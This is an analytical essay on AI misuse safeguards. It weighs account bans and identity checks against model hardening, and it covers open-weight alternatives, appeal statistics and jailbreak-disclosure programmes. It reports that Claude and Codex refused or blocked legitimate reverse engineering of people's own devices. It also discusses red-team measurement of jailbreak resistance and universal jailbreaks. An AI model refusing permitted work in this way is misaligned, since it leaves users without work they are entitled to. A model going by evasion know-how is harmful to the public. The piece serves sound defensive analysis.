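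For most existing safety tests, internet searches and open-weight models without safeguards are enough to do most of the tasks, so a jailbroken model gives misusers hardly any extra help. Even weak models scored well on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used test, and most models scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. Banning someone from a service over such a task prevents little harm if they are willing to switch to these alternatives.

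Brown and colleagues removed the easy questions from their test, but the remaining questions were hard only for fairly small or old models, namely Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B. Three stronger models had to agree on each answer, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, have downloadable weights. An attacker who could run either one would therefore have gained almost nothing from GPT-5 on these questions. For multiple-choice questions at least, the closed model's advantage in 2025 was far larger over what a person could run on a good home computer than over the best model they could download.

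The strong model probably still has a bigger advantage on longer projects, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row. Kimi K3's results on the simulated network are an example.

### The same bans with three different alternatives

Suppose 1,000 people are planning attacks with a closed model that they know how to misuse, and each has a 10% chance of success. The company bans half of them before they attack. Without the bans, those 500 people would have carried out about 50 successful attacks. Some of them now give up, and the others switch to an open-weight model. The better the open-weight model is, the more of them switch.

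| The open-weight model is | Banned users who switch | Chance of success with it | Attacks they still carry out | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year behind | 60% | 1% | 3 | 47 |
| Six months behind | 75% | 4% | 15 | 35 |
| Level | 90% | 10% | 45 | 5 |

The percentages are invented, but they show that the number of attacks prevented depends heavily on something the company doesn't control. The company bans 500 people in every row, so its own statistics would be the same whether it had prevented 47 attacks or five.

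One company can also be in several rows, depending on the type of misuse. An old open-weight model can already write a convincing scam email, so open-weight models match the company's model for that purpose. They are probably still some months behind at breaking into a network without human help.

The rows also change with time. If open-weight models stay six months behind, then in six months anyone will be able to download roughly what the company is withholding today. Bans on today's model therefore delay this kind of misuse more than they prevent it, unless the attacker loses interest or someone fixes the security weakness first. If an attack depends on one software flaw, six months could be enough time to fix it.

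### What criminals use

So far, most criminals seem to prefer mainstream AI products. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels. They found that most AI adoption was of mainstream, legitimate tools, and that the safeguards on these tools were having a real effect. Criminals used AI mainly in businesses that were already automated, such as social media bots, search result manipulation and some romance scams.

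Hughes and colleagues also doubt that jailbroken models are turning beginners into hackers. Unskilled people found ready-made attack scripts more useful than AI-written code, and newcomers wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. These people may be more likely to replace a chatbot with a ready-made script than with an open-weight model. However, the study came out in March 2026, before GLM-5.2, and does not cover states or serious organised crime.

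There is some demand for models without safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found that 62.5% advertised applications built on such models. In other listings, skilled users explained how to run one privately. The researchers had searched for the names of uncensored models, so the 62.5% doesn't mean that most criminals use them. WormGPT and some other products were said to run on GPT-J-6B, a small model from 2021, so a customer who left ChatGPT for WormGPT would have got far less help.

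Some banned users, such as the operator of the chikungunya platform, went back to Claude even though open-weight models were available. This suggests they found Claude worth the trouble, but also that new accounts were easy to get. If identity checks make it much harder to return, more of these users will probably switch to open-weight models.

Running the best open-weight models privately takes some effort. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 320 gigabytes, many times the memory of a home computer's graphics card. A misuser can rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model, but then they have an account that the provider can close. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best closed ones within a year, so a beginner who wants complete privacy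 may be about a year behind.

Money is a smaller obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Open-weight models can also be less reliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at some multistage attacks but violate instructions in other tests. A hacker has good reason to want an agent that follows instructions, since one that doesn't could alert the victim.

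More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. Attackers could also have used GLM-5.3 without anyone knowing, since a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker ran privately.

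### The least protected closed service

A misuser refused by one company may be able to switch to another company's less protected model instead of an open-weight one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security depends on the least secure capable models an attacker can reach. In FAR.AI's tests, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between companies. An attacker who knows this will start with the model that is cheapest to jailbreak, so making the most secure model even more secure won't affect them.

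Some misusers don't need a jailbreak. In early 2026, people used Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues cite this as a harm that a public product allowed without any special adaptation. Someone banned from another service for requesting such pictures could easily have switched to Grok.

Misusers who move to another closed service are a less serious problem than those who move to an open-weight model, because the new company can still fix its safeguards and ban them. Each move also gives another company a chance to catch them. If four companies each had an independent 20% chance of noticing an attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 59%. But attackers are most likely to choose careless companies, which add little to the overall chance of detection.

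FAR.AI therefore proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. Governments could require it of any company that wants to sell them AI. If the weakest services met such a standard, bans at the stronger ones would prevent more harm, but misusers could still switch to open-weight models.

### Making open-weight misuse harder

A developer can train refusals into an open-weight model, but AISI says that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Separate classifiers have a similar problem, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier for text and images, could help an honest company that hosts someone else's model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal running the model privately.

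Developers can instead test how dangerous a model could become before releasing it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. This test is much better than counting refusals because it accounts for misusers removing the model's refusals. It protects the public only if developers hold back models that prove too dangerous, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

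Websites that host models can also remove the worst ones. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left many similar models up. Its policy forbids models designed for malicious hacking, and a model with its refusals removed isn't necessarily designed for that. Taking models down would mostly hinder people who can't remove the refusals themselves, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

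Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. Two weeks might be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones.

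Anthropic used a longer head start to give Mythos Preview to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But a fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can help attackers. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

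Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Defences like this work against every attacker, including one whose model nobody can monitor. For biology, the equivalent would be controls on physical steps, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order.

Defenders can use the same open-weight models as misusers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when AI agents hacked it earlier in the year, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week the way ransomware gangs can.

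## Who bears the cost of mistakes and identity checks

Some of the people who leave Claude or ChatGPT for an open-weight model have done nothing wrong. In autumn 2026, owners of smart TVs, baby monitors and other gadgets were using coding agents to reverse engineer their devices, working out how the software operates without the maker's help. Some wanted to remove adverts, and others wanted to revive devices that the maker had abandoned. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Claude began refusing this work and that OpenAI restricted or banned some users of Codex, its coding agent.

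Koebler thinks AI companies are protecting hardware companies from their own customers. He argues that AI developers scraped the internet to build their models, yet stop people from using those models to take control of things they own. Running a model privately takes skill and money that most TV owners don't have.

The user campaign No AI Lockout is more concerned with procedure and wants every private appeal to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". Opponents of identity checks argue that people should be able to ask about an illness or a violent partner without handing over a passport, and that people without one shouldn't lose a tool that others use for work.

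The main reply is that misuse also has victims, who can't appeal. A patient whose hospital loses its records to ransomware never agreed to that risk, so a company may reasonably refuse many harmless requests to stop one such attack. But banning someone for repairing a TV doesn't stop any attack, and the risk of ransomware doesn't justify leaving a mistake uncorrected once the user has pointed it out.

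### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes the number of bans it overturns on appeal:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded | Bans overturned, as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

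Neither percentage measures how often bans are mistaken. The owners of about 96% of banned accounts never appeal, and some of them may be innocent people who gave up. Some of those who do appeal have broken the rules. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself, so it can repeat its original mistake.

To estimate the number of wrongful bans, we would need to know the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, a, and the share of their appeals that succeed, r. If every overturned ban was a mistake, then

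wrongful bans = bans overturned ÷ (a × r)

The published figures for late 2025 are consistent with very different numbers of mistaken bans. If half of wrongly banned people appealed and 80% of those who appealed succeeded, Anthropic would have made 4,250 mistakes, or 0.3% of its bans. If only 5% appealed and 30% of those succeeded, it would have made about 113,000, or 7.8%.

Fake accounts make the error rate look even lower, because each ban adds to the total number of bans, but someone who runs 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each one. If 90% of the accounts banned in late 2025 were fake, the 4,250 mistakes would be 2.9% of the bans on real customers.

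凤凰网's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) used the 2026 figures to call appeals nearly useless. It assumed that most people who appeal are genuine heavy users, which may be wrong because resellers who have lost valuable accounts can also appeal. Appeals succeeded for 42,000 accounts. The success rate was about three times as high as in late 2025, which could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes or that it had become better at correcting them.

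### Reasons, notice and appeals

On 23 October 2026, a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had banned his account for "cyber abuse". He had been reverse engineering a Samsung TV and said he had never used OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities or write exploits. He also lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account, told him it had been "incorrectly deactivated" and apologised, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

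VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a four-year-old account after its owner tried reverse engineering with Codex, and that a developer received a warning after a security review of their own code. OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni said on 26 October that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted by mistake.

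The notice log4j received at least named the kind of violation, so he could explain publicly why he thought the notice was wrong. A Claude user in Georgia had less to answer, because the letter he received and published in October did not specify which rule he had broken. It said only that Anthropic's automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them.

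Anthropic's help page on warnings and appeals lists general reasons for bans, such as repeated violations or opening an account in an unsupported country. Banned users can appeal by logging in and filling in a form, but Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal. They can also export their data, which matters to people who keep work in their accounts, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

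Publicity may help more than the form does. OpenAI reversed log4j's ban after the dispute drew a lot of attention online, though the attention may not have been the reason. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a clearer example from social media. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta's staff, but got the accounts back only after The New York Times intervened.

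Meta announced in March that AI would make more of the decisions about bans and appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain bans and let a human review appeals. Meta said that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had issued the bans the newspaper asked about.

Even if Meta's figure is right, it may still be better for a person to hear appeals. A system that misreads a novelist's account once will probably misread it again on appeal. A person who makes slightly more mistakes overall can still correct many of the system's mistakes, because people and systems tend to get different cases wrong.

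### People without the right document

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from just over a billion in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half are children whose births were never registered, and Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude anyway. An identity check could therefore exclude fewer than 400 million adults, many of whom probably lack a good internet connection too.

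People without identification are mostly poor. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* reports that over 85% of them live in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, and that 412 million are in Sub-Saharan Africa. About 80% of adults there have an ID, but in nine countries the figure is below 70%. In Niger, men are about 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one. Rural and less educated people also tend to have lower rates of ID ownership.

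Besides copies and digital IDs, Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, which governments often issue to people waiting for a replacement card. It also refuses student cards, employee badges and bank cards. An ID has to be legible and undamaged and include a photo. Anthropic accepts only government-issued IDs, so a refugee whose only card comes from the United Nations apparently couldn't use it.

Users can retry with a better photo or another document, and then contact Anthropic. That should help someone who took a blurry picture, but is of little use to someone with no acceptable document.

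The selfie check can also treat people unequally. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on about 18 million photos. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap for Asian faces. The rate of failing to match two photos of the same person varied much less between groups.

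In an identity check, a false match mostly lets an impostor use somebody else's passport, while a missed match locks out the passport's owner. The largest differences in that study were in false matches, so they mean that a thief might find Black and Asian users' stolen documents easier to use, not that honest users would fail 10 to 100 times as often. The algorithms it tested are seven years old, and Anthropic's help page gives no error rates for the system the company uses now.

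False matches would hurt honest users more if a company compared every new selfie with the faces of people it had banned. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million and the ban list has 100,000 faces. If the comparisons are independent, an innocent newcomer has a 9.5% chance of a false match. For a group with ten times the false-match rate, the chance is 63%. Comparing document numbers instead would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would miss a banned person who came back with a different document.

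### Russian passports

Russian users began reporting a wave of Claude bans on 1 October 2026. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) says that Anthropic cited suspicious signals in its letters. Roman Maresov, an executive at the Russian technology company Yandex, was among those banned. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so bans on people there are consistent with its published rules.

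Later complaints came from Russians living elsewhere. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic asked him to verify his identity and blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. Russians in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences, and one banned user said his appeal had failed. Anthropic supports Claude in New Zealand, and its published policy doesn't mention citizenship.

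Anthropic has confirmed that it checks some users' identities and may then ban them for several reasons, including creating an account in an unsupported place. It has not confirmed that a Russian passport leads to a ban, and it had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Meduza found that some users with Chinese passports had passed the checks, although Anthropic doesn't support China either.

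Alternatively, a user might have opened the account in Russia before moving, or might work for a Russian company. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules exclude companies registered in unsupported countries and their employees, even those living where Claude is available. The rules also exclude companies controlled by people or organisations from those countries. Anthropic's list of supported countries had not changed since May, although rumours in November presented these rules as a new ban.

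The bans in New Zealand and Georgia could also come from treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives, which is unreliable for emigrants. Many Russians moved to Georgia and Armenia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, some because they opposed the war. A visa or residence permit would show where they live now, and Anthropic could ask for one before banning them.

The rules on countries help prevent misuse. They gave Anthropic its official reason for banning the two researchers who designed toxins in state-supported programmes, so it didn't have to prove that they meant harm. But the same rules also cover an accountant in Berlin who works for a Russian company.

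Governments can also require companies to discriminate by nationality. In June, the US Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but they would all have had to prove their citizenship, and everyone else would still have lost access.

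### Privacy and sensitive questions

A leak of passport photos can't be reversed the way a wrongful ban can. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a customer service contractor. Users had sent those photos to appeal decisions about their age. In 2024, 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which verified identities for companies such as TikTok and Uber, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. An intruder could have used them to access images of people's identity documents.

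Neither incident involved Persona, which carries out Anthropic's checks. Persona encrypts the data and must delete it within limits Anthropic sets, but this one company still holds documents from many people. Its contract also lets it use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

The damage from a breach depends on how many identity documents the verifier holds. If it holds five million and has a 1% chance each year of losing them all, it exposes 50,000 a year on average. If only 50,000 users of high-risk services have to verify, the average falls to 500. Deleting images soon after a successful check would reduce the average further, though the company needs to keep some record to recognise people it has banned.

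Attaching a real name to conversations also makes them more sensitive. Users tell chatbots about abortions, addictions and crimes at work, and police with a warrant can ask for the records. A free account with no payment card gives a frightened person some protection, which an identity check would remove. Many other users have already given the company a card, so they aren't anonymous now.

Fear of surveillance can change what people read even when the reading is legal. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles dropped after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Other events may explain part of the drop. Nobody has published a similar study of identity checks at an AI company. A company could run one by introducing the checks in some places earlier than others and comparing how often users ask about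 health or domestic violence.

### Researchers who test safeguards

Boucher quotes a 2024 argument that the major AI companies' terms prohibit much of the research people do to find and report jailbreaks. According to the argument, misusers ignore the terms, while honest researchers worry about lawsuits and about losing accounts they need for other work.

Researchers would face legal risk if a court accepted Microsoft's copyright argument, but they are more likely to lose their accounts. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined researchers' request to recommend an exemption for studying generative AI, largely because it thought the problem came from companies' control over accounts rather than from the copyright statute.

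The researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments that year. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows agreed disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Any misuser can claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people, or have someone independent review suspensions.

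Companies now offer some of this. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper write that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they pay only accepted researchers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but anyone can take part without signing one. Participants can report the same jailbreak to other developers and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

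Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent partly because acknowledging a flaw creates a record that could later help someone sue them.

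Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed is sensible, because misusers could copy it the day it was published. Secrecy is harder to justify after the fix, when the public could use the information to judge how safe the model was. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want researchers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected companies sooner. They also propose an independent clearing house to grade reports and coordinate repairs. The clearing house would verify researchers' identities, a burden researchers would probably accept more readily if it protected them from bans.

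In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released an early version of such a system, FLARE-AI. The tool sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software fixes since 1988, but it depends on AI companies choosing to respond.

### Who pays for hardening

Hardening rarely requires anyone's name, but it also burdens some users more than others. A penetration tester may trigger a cyber classifier every day, while someone who uses Claude to plan meals hardly ever will. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that Anthropic's restrictions also affected legitimate developers and people doing basic troubleshooting.

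Anthropic reduces the damage by passing flagged requests to a weaker model. In Claude Code, the session then stays on that model, the older Opus 4.8, until the user switches back (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*). The user still loses some of the capability they are paying for, but that is much milder than losing an account for 11 days.

Trusted-access schemes help professionals more than hobbyists, because a testing firm can show certificates and client references that a person with an annoying television doesn't have. Matt Brown, a penetration tester who analyses devices with AI, told Koebler's outlet that the companies' filters err on the strict side. He is buying hardware to run models himself because the rules "will randomly change without warning". According to VPNLab.io, he has used GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his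 propane tank.

So I would not assume that replacing identity checks with stronger classifiers makes the burden fairer.

 It moves much of the cost from people without passports to people whose ordinary work resembles an attack.

### Fairer checks and fairer bans

The simplest remedy is to require identification only for uses dangerous enough to justify it, such as writing exploits or advanced virology. Most people without documents would then keep everything they currently use, and the verifier would hold far fewer passport records. However, replacement accounts for the ordinary model would stay cheap, as they do under OpenAI's checks.

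An employer, university or professional body could vouch for people who lack an identity document. A phone number is a poor substitute, since about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card. Another option is a refundable deposit, which doesn't require a name. With a deposit of $50, an attacker who loses 20 accounts before a jailbreak works would forfeit $1,000, while an honest customer would eventually get the money back. But $50 is a lot in Niger, and a wrongly banned user wouldn't get it back until an appeal succeeded.

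Cryptography offers a way to make bans last without collecting names. A government office or bank checks a person once and puts a signed credential on their phone, containing a secret number k. When the person joins company C, the phone computes a pseudonym

P = H(k, C)

where H is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the company that P comes from a genuine credential without revealing k or the person's name. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym at the same company, so a banned user can't simply sign up again. It produces a different one at every other company, so companies can't combine their records to follow a person around.

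Because of that privacy, companies couldn't share bans and would have no name to give the police. The issuer could keep a sealed record that a court could order it to open, but users would then have to trust the issuer and the court. People could still rent out their credentials. The privacy is probably worth these drawbacks for ordinary accounts, where the aim is mostly to stop people from coming back after a ban, but a company has good reason to want users' names if its service helps with dangerous viruses.

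These credentials could also exclude more people than passports do. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID for online transactions in 2024. Even in the surveyed countries that offer such an ID, only about 32% of adults said they had one. Companies would therefore need to accept paper documents as well.

Companies could explain bans better with little downside. They could name the rule and give the approximate date of the violation without revealing how they detected it, and could still withhold the details when they suspect a weapons project. Someone who lost an account over a TV could then explain what they were doing, and a Russian in New Zealand could send a visa.

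Human review is affordable too. If each of the 398,000 appeals in early 2026 took ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 66,000 hours, or six months' work for roughly 80 people. Harder cases would take longer, but reviewers could handle the accounts in an obvious fake network as a group. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for suspensions and forbids them from deciding complaints by automated means alone. However, Anthropic says only some features of Claude.ai fall under the law, so it may not protect someone who loses an account over a private chat.

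A company could also measure its error rate directly by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If they checked 2,000 and found 1% were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.6% and 1.5%. They should sample individual customers separately from networks of fake accounts, because thousands of easy decisions about fake accounts could otherwise hide a high error rate among real people.

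## How to divide effort between hardening and sanctions

A company that hires a reviewer to check bans could instead have hired someone to improve a classifier or investigate suspicious accounts. The sensible test is how much harm the next dollar or employee would prevent, which can differ a lot from how much good a safeguard has done so far. For example, a classifier that already stops most attacks may be very expensive to improve, while two more investigators might clear a backlog of serious cases.

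In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic transferred people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. To check whether such a decision was right, a company needs a common unit for comparing measures as different as a classifier and a ban, and Clymer and colleagues use the misuser's time.

### Measuring safeguards in lost time

Their method is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask to work toward causing a particular kind of large-scale harm. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The company scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each red team member's results form a curve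 showing how many requests they got answered in a given time.

Clymer and colleagues want the test to overstate how well a novice would do. The testers are better at jailbreaking than most novices and can start with the easiest requests. They own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might go easy on a model to speed up its launch. The company patches the safeguards every 24 hours, or sooner if a tester gets three requests answered, because the experts in this hypothetical case think a novice could use only about three answers a day.

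Each ban counts as lost time, and a separate red team estimates how much time by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods the testers can't use, which might include buying stolen documents.

The last step compares the total time with how long misusers will persist, which experts have to estimate.

### From lost time to expected harm

The central equation is

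p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The number of harmful requests the misuser has got answered |
| Q | The number of such requests a misuser makes per day with a model that has no safeguards |
| r/Q | The days that r requests take without safeguards |
| E(r) | The extra days spent getting past the safeguards for r requests, which vary from person to person |
| p_pre(t) | The chance that an attempt succeeds after t days with the unprotected model |
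| p_post(t) | The same chance with the protected model |

The misuser has the same chance of success with r answers from either model, but getting them from the protected model takes E(r) days longer.

To get the annual risk, multiply the number of attempts per year (a) by the damage from a successful one (D) and by the average chance of success:

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Here f_T(t) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The baseline, R_none, is the risk in a world without the assistant, and the uplift is R_post − R_none. The paper's baseline formula uses p_pre, apparently by mistake, because the paper defines a separate p_none for this case. With p_pre, a company would be comparing its protected model with an unprotected one, and even weak safeguards would make the assistant appear to reduce risk.

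Suppose someone needs 200 answers and would ask ten questions a day without safeguards, which would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes half a day per answer, E(200) is 100 days and the total is 120. If the company also bans each account after 20 answers, and every account takes three days to set up, the ten accounts add 30 days and bring the total to 150.

The effect on harm depends on how long people persist. Suppose the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/60), so that people give up after 60 days on average. Suppose also that one in ten of those who get all 200 answers carries out a successful attack, and that 50 in every 10,000 attempts would have succeeded without an AI assistant.

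| Safeguards | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Successes added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72% | 717 | 667 |
| Bans only | 50 | 43% | 435 | 385 |
| Hardening only | 120 | 14% | 135 | 85 |
| Both | 150 | 8% | 82 | 32 |

Bans prevent 282 successful attacks if the company has not hardened its assistant, but only 53 if it has. Those 53 are still most of the 85 successful attacks that the hardened assistant would add without bans.

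A company can compare two proposals in the same way. Suppose $2 million would buy either a classifier that raises the evasion time from 0.5 to 0.6 days per answer, or identity checks that raise the time to set up an account from three days to six. The classifier adds 20 days and the identity checks add 30, so the checks are the better buy unless they burden honest users much more.

### After a universal jailbreak

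The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* points out that after a model launches, more people try to get past its safeguards, and they find new methods. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working while the model is in use. If the red team's results predict that risk will pass the threshold, the company has a month to fix the problem.

Clymer and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether a month was enough. In it, novices start their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. People who are partway through an attempt begin to progress as fast as they would with an unprotected model, but they still need time to finish, so the risk rises gradually. With the settings they chose, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, which left the company two months to spare. If it had no fix by then,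 it could restrict access to the model.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, although a well-publicised one could easily attract more people. The three months would also fall to almost zero for an attack that takes only a few days.

For slower projects, the result favours spending money on finding jailbreaks early. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the company pay people who report jailbreaks, and even buy jailbreaks on the black market once the price falls to what a novice might pay.

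### What the time model leaves out

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A company can choose pessimistic values for these inputs, but if they are too pessimistic, it will keep raising false alarms. The method also works poorly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are so many routes to harm that experts can't write a representative set of requests.

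The model leaves out fear of punishment, which is its most important omission for deciding how to divide effort. It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year and counts only the time each one takes. The hypothetical company reports its worst users to the authorities, but the model leaves out any deterrent effect this has. Suppose the threat of arrest deterred one novice in five. The 82 successes in the last row of the table would fall to 66 if those people gave up altogether, or to 76 if they went ahead without AI.

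*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models cyberattacks using separate quantities for the number of attackers and the number of attempts, so an analyst could represent deterrence as a fall in the number of attackers. The models also estimate each step of an attack with and without AI, which helps to identify the steps where extra defensive spending would help most.

### When hardening makes detection more valuable

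Hardening and detection can be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of detecting each attempt. If hardening raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from 10 to 100, the chance of detecting at least one rises from about 18% to 87%, with no improvement in the detector.

The table of successes understates this effect because the company in that example banned people after every 20 answers. Suppose it instead bans them after every 20 attempts, and hardening makes each answer take ten attempts. Getting 200 answers then takes 2,000 attempts and 100 accounts, so setting up accounts takes 300 days instead of 30. The whole project takes 420 days, and only about one person in 1,000 would persist that long.

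Detection helps hardening too. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, Clifford notes that monitoring can reveal new weaknesses, which the company can then fix. If a company stopped monitoring, its classifiers would probably get slowly worse as attackers discovered methods its engineers never saw.

Economists have had a similar debate about safety rules, which apply before an accident, and lawsuits, which come afterwards. They generally treated the two as substitutes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that relying on negligence lawsuits alone is inefficient under uncertainty, and that safety rules can correct this.

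### When one can replace the other

Hardening a model doesn't always increase the value of a better detector. The table shows what a company gains by doubling q, the chance of detecting each attempt.

| Attempts the attacker needs | Change in q | Chance of detecting at least one | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% to 0.4% | 2% to 4% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.2% to 0.4% | 18% to 33% | 15 |
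| 10 | 2% to 4% | 18% to 34% | 15 |
| 100 | 2% to 4% | 87% to 98% | 12 |

Hardening a model makes an improvement in detection far more valuable when the detector is weak. When the detector is stronger, hardening makes the same improvement slightly less valuable, because the company already catches most attackers who need 100 attempts. The effect reverses when an attacker needs about 1/q attempts, where q is the chance of detecting each attempt. If q is 2%, that is 50 attempts. Beyond that point, hardening and detection start to substitute for each other, so a company that has done plenty of one can spend less on the other.

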